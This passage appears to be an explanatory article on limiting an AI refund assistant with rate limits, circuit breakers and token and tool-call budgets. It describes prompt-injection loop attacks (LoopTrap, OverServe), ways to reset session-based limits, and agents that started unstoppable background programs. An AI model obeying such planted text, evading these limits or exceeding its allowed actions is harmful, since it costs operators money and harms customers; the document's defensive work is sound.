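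Repeated failures are also a warning sign, because an assistant that gets five errors in a row probably won't succeed on the sixth attempt and may be trying to issue refunds it shouldn't.

| What the shop limits | Setting | What the limit catches |
|---|---|---|
| Number of refunds | b = 5, r = 10 an hour | A fast loop |
| Total refunded | $1,000 in 24 hours | A fault that runs overnight |
| Refunds to one card | Two in 30 days | One person who collects many refunds |
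| Email recipients | 20 different addresses an hour | A mass email in one call |
| Failed refunds in a row | Five | A loop against a broken service |

When the assistant reaches one of the last four limits, the shop may want to stop its refunds or emails altogether. Programmers call a switch that does this a circuit breaker. In ordinary software, a circuit breaker often tries again by itself after a pause, which suits a server that was briefly down. A mistaken refund loop would resume after the pause, so the shop's breaker should stay off until an employee has found the cause and reset the breaker. The assistant must not be able to reset it, and a restart should not reset it either.

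The stop should act where the calls pass through, for example by switching off the payment connector in the broker. It can't recall requests already sent, and it may not take effect immediately. In AWS's gateway, setting a caller's rate to zero blocks that caller, but changes take up to 30 seconds to apply, according to AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway*.

### Could the shop use AWS's limits?

In 2026, AWS added rate limits to its gateway for requests, model tokens and open connections. AWS says it chose these three measures because a retry loop shows up as requests, heavy reasoning as tokens, and a long research session as an open connection.

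The gateway counts requests per second or per minute. The lowest limit above zero therefore seems to be one request a minute, which would allow about 120 refunds in two hours, worth $6,000. That is far less than $360,000, but the shop wanted no more than 25 refunds.

AWS's rules can allow or block a call based on earlier calls, over periods of up to 24 hours. AWS's examples allow three transfers in five minutes, keep the total below 3,000, or require a minute's wait after each completed transfer. But starting a new session resets these counts. In AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a bank's agent may trade up to $60,000 in one session, so ten sessions could reach $600,000.

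The shop could route all refunds through one session whose identifier its own software sets. AWS processes only one authorization at a time in each session, so customers might have to wait, but this hardly matters at 10 refunds an hour. The shop should first test what happens to a request without an identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* says the gateway rejects it when such a rule is in place, while the post about the bank says the gateway creates a new identifier. If the post is right, leaving out the identifier would reset the count.

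The rule printed in the bank example also doesn't match its description. It is supposed to limit the total value of trades, but it adds up a cost field from price lookups. An agent that looked up one price and then traded five times would use much less of its limit than it should.

AWS warns customers not to rely on the gateway's rate limits alone for security, so the shop should keep its own counter in the refund service and use the gateway's limits as additional protection.

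### Loops that do not end

A loop can be expensive even if it never calls a sensitive tool. OWASP calls the broader problem unbounded consumption. One form is "denial of wallet", in which an attacker triggers so many paid operations that the operator can't afford the bill. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* recommends user quotas, timeouts, and monitoring for unusual use. Most of the entry concerns people who send too many requests to a model or try to copy it. Only one of its 15 measures, a limit on queued and total actions, directly caps how much an agent does. The risk moved from tenth to sixth place in OWASP's 2026 list, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*.

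Some loops are mistakes in the code. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call a model or tool repeatedly without an effective limit. Their program reconstructed the possible paths through each project, including those that an agent framework creates implicitly, and looked for paths that lead back to such a call. It reported 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects.

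The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In an example assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the program adds a request for "a real output" and calls the model again. The program never stops if the model keeps returning empty answers.

Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed loop, but the real share may be higher because the program could find only loops that are visible in the code. It couldn't detect an agent that keeps working without making progress. The study also doesn't show how often the loops occur in practice.

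Many frameworks let developers cap the number of turns, but the cap has to cover the whole task, including retries. Suppose a shop's assistant may take 10 turns for each attempt to resolve a complaint, and a second program starts a new attempt whenever it rejects the answer. After 100 attempts, the assistant may have taken 1,000 turns without exceeding its cap.

Some agents also start work that continues without them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested agents with access to email, the chat service Discord and a file system. It reports that they fell into long conversations that used up resources and, in response to harmless requests, started background programs with no condition for stopping. A cap on the agent's turns doesn't end such a program, so the operator needs a time limit on everything that runs in the sandbox.

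### Loops that an attacker causes

An attacker can keep an agent running by making it treat its task as unfinished. *LoopTrap* (2026) tested this with eight agents on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Simple hostile text in the material the agents read raised the number of steps 2.33-fold on average. The paper also presents a stronger method that probes an agent for weaknesses and then adapts the text to them.

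Text that triggers repeated actions can look harmless. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into 50 languages. *OverServe* (2026) combines an ordinary-looking prompt with a tool that truthfully reports a task's status. Together they keep the agent calling tools, but a reviewer who checks them separately may approve both.

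Checking the final answer doesn't reveal this kind of attack either. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) studied MCP servers that draw an agent into long chains of tool calls. According to the summary in *Clawdrain* (2026), the agent's final answer stayed correct. The customer would notice at most a delay, and the shop would find out about the attack from its bill. A cap on tool calls limits all these attacks because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

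### Budgets for model tokens and tool calls

Long loops cost more than their number of steps suggests, because the application sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 model tokens, step n sends 2,000·n of them, and the total after n steps is:

`2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2`

Ten steps send 110,000 tokens in total, and 100 steps send 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, but the bill still grows faster than the number of steps.

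AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate budgets for each pass through the agent's loop, each task and each day. The budget per pass catches a single step that runs out of control, the task budget catches a task that takes too many steps, and the daily budget catches high use spread over many tasks. Software outside the agent should check these budgets before each call, since an alert afterwards doesn't prevent the cost. AWS also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, which can incur one charge from the outside service and another when the model processes the result.

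AWS also advises slowing an agent down as it approaches its daily budget, so that a busy day doesn't cause a sudden shutdown. A runaway session should be stopped rather than slowed.

### Why a spending cap can come too late

A token budget limits the bill for the model, but it doesn't protect the shop's customers. The engineering blog post *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* (tianpan.co) describes the sequence in many agents. The model returns a response with several tool calls, the gateway counts the tokens, and the agent's software runs the tools. The gateway checks the budget only when the agent next calls the model, after the tools have run.

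Suppose the shop's assistant has nearly used up its budget, and its next response contains calls to refund an order, email the customer and close the complaint. All three run before the next budget check. The gateway then blocks the next model call, and the dashboard shows that the cap worked, even though it stopped none of the three actions.

The gateway also can't determine in advance exactly how many tokens a response will use. AWS's gateway estimates the tokens in a request, subtracts that estimate from the limit, and corrects the figure when the response arrives, so a long response can exceed the limit before the gateway has counted it.

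Checking the budget before every tool call would solve part of the problem, but token use is a poor guide to harm. The blog post compares a 100-token call that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that change nothing. It suggests a second budget for actions, based on whether they affect outsiders and whether anyone can undo them. An assistant that has used 99% of its token budget could still run a harmless search, while one at 80% might have to stop before sending an external email.

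In the second example, stopping the assistant after it issues the refund but before it sends the email leaves the customer uninformed. It is safer to reserve enough budget for the whole task before the first sensitive call, or to pass an unfinished task to an employee with a list of what the assistant has done.

### What a rate limit cannot prevent

A rate limit doesn't help when one call does all the damage. The single request that deleted PocketOS's database would have passed any limit above zero. Calls like that need narrow permissions, approval or a delay.

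A rate limit also lets slow misuse through. Somebody who gets the assistant to issue two false refunds a day stays far below 10 an hour and may never trigger an alert. At $50 each, the refunds total about $3,000 a month. The shop could find them by regularly comparing all refunds with returned parcels and complaints.

Tight limits also hinder honest customers. If a delivery van breaks down and 40 parcels arrive late, the shop may have good reason to issue 40 refunds in an hour. Instead of rejecting the refunds above the limit, it can hold them for an employee to review. This protects the money but makes those customers wait.

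An attacker can also use up the allowance on purpose. If 10 false refund requests an hour exhaust it, nobody else gets an automatic refund. A daily limit for each customer makes this harder, although an attacker with many accounts can get around it. AWS's gateway applies rate limits before the policy check, and AWS notes that calls the policy later refuses still use up the allowance. The shop should instead run its refund policy first and count only refunds that pass. It then needs a separate limit on refused attempts, or an attacker could flood the policy check with requests.

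### Choosing the numbers

The shop can start with its own records. Suppose that over the past 90 days, it never had a good reason to issue more than eight refunds in an hour or five within a few minutes. A bucket with b = 5 and r = 10 an hour would allow nearly all of those refunds. The shop can check this by replaying the 90 days against the limit and counting the genuine refunds that the limit would have held.

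The shop then decides how much it can afford to lose before somebody notices a fault. If L is that amount, the bound gives the highest acceptable refill rate:

`r = (L / v − b) / t`

With L = $1,500, refunds of up to $50, b = 5 and two hours until an employee reacts, the maximum r is (1,500 / 50 − 5) / 2 = 12.5 refunds an hour. The shop chose 10, which is more than it handles in its busiest normal hour and below this maximum.

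If the shop can afford to lose only $500, the formula gives 2.5 refunds an hour, too few for normal business. The shop can bring r back to 10 an hour by either lowering the cap on each automatic refund from $50 to $20 or making sure somebody reacts within 30 minutes instead of two hours. A daily cap of $500 wouldn't solve the problem if genuine refunds sometimes reach $700 a day, because it would block some of them.

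Before enforcing a new limit, the shop can run it in a mode that only records what it would have refused. AWS and Microsoft both offer such a mode. The limit gives no protection during the trial, so the trial should be short. The shop should also repeat the calculation before busy periods, such as the weeks after Christmas, when many customers return gifts.
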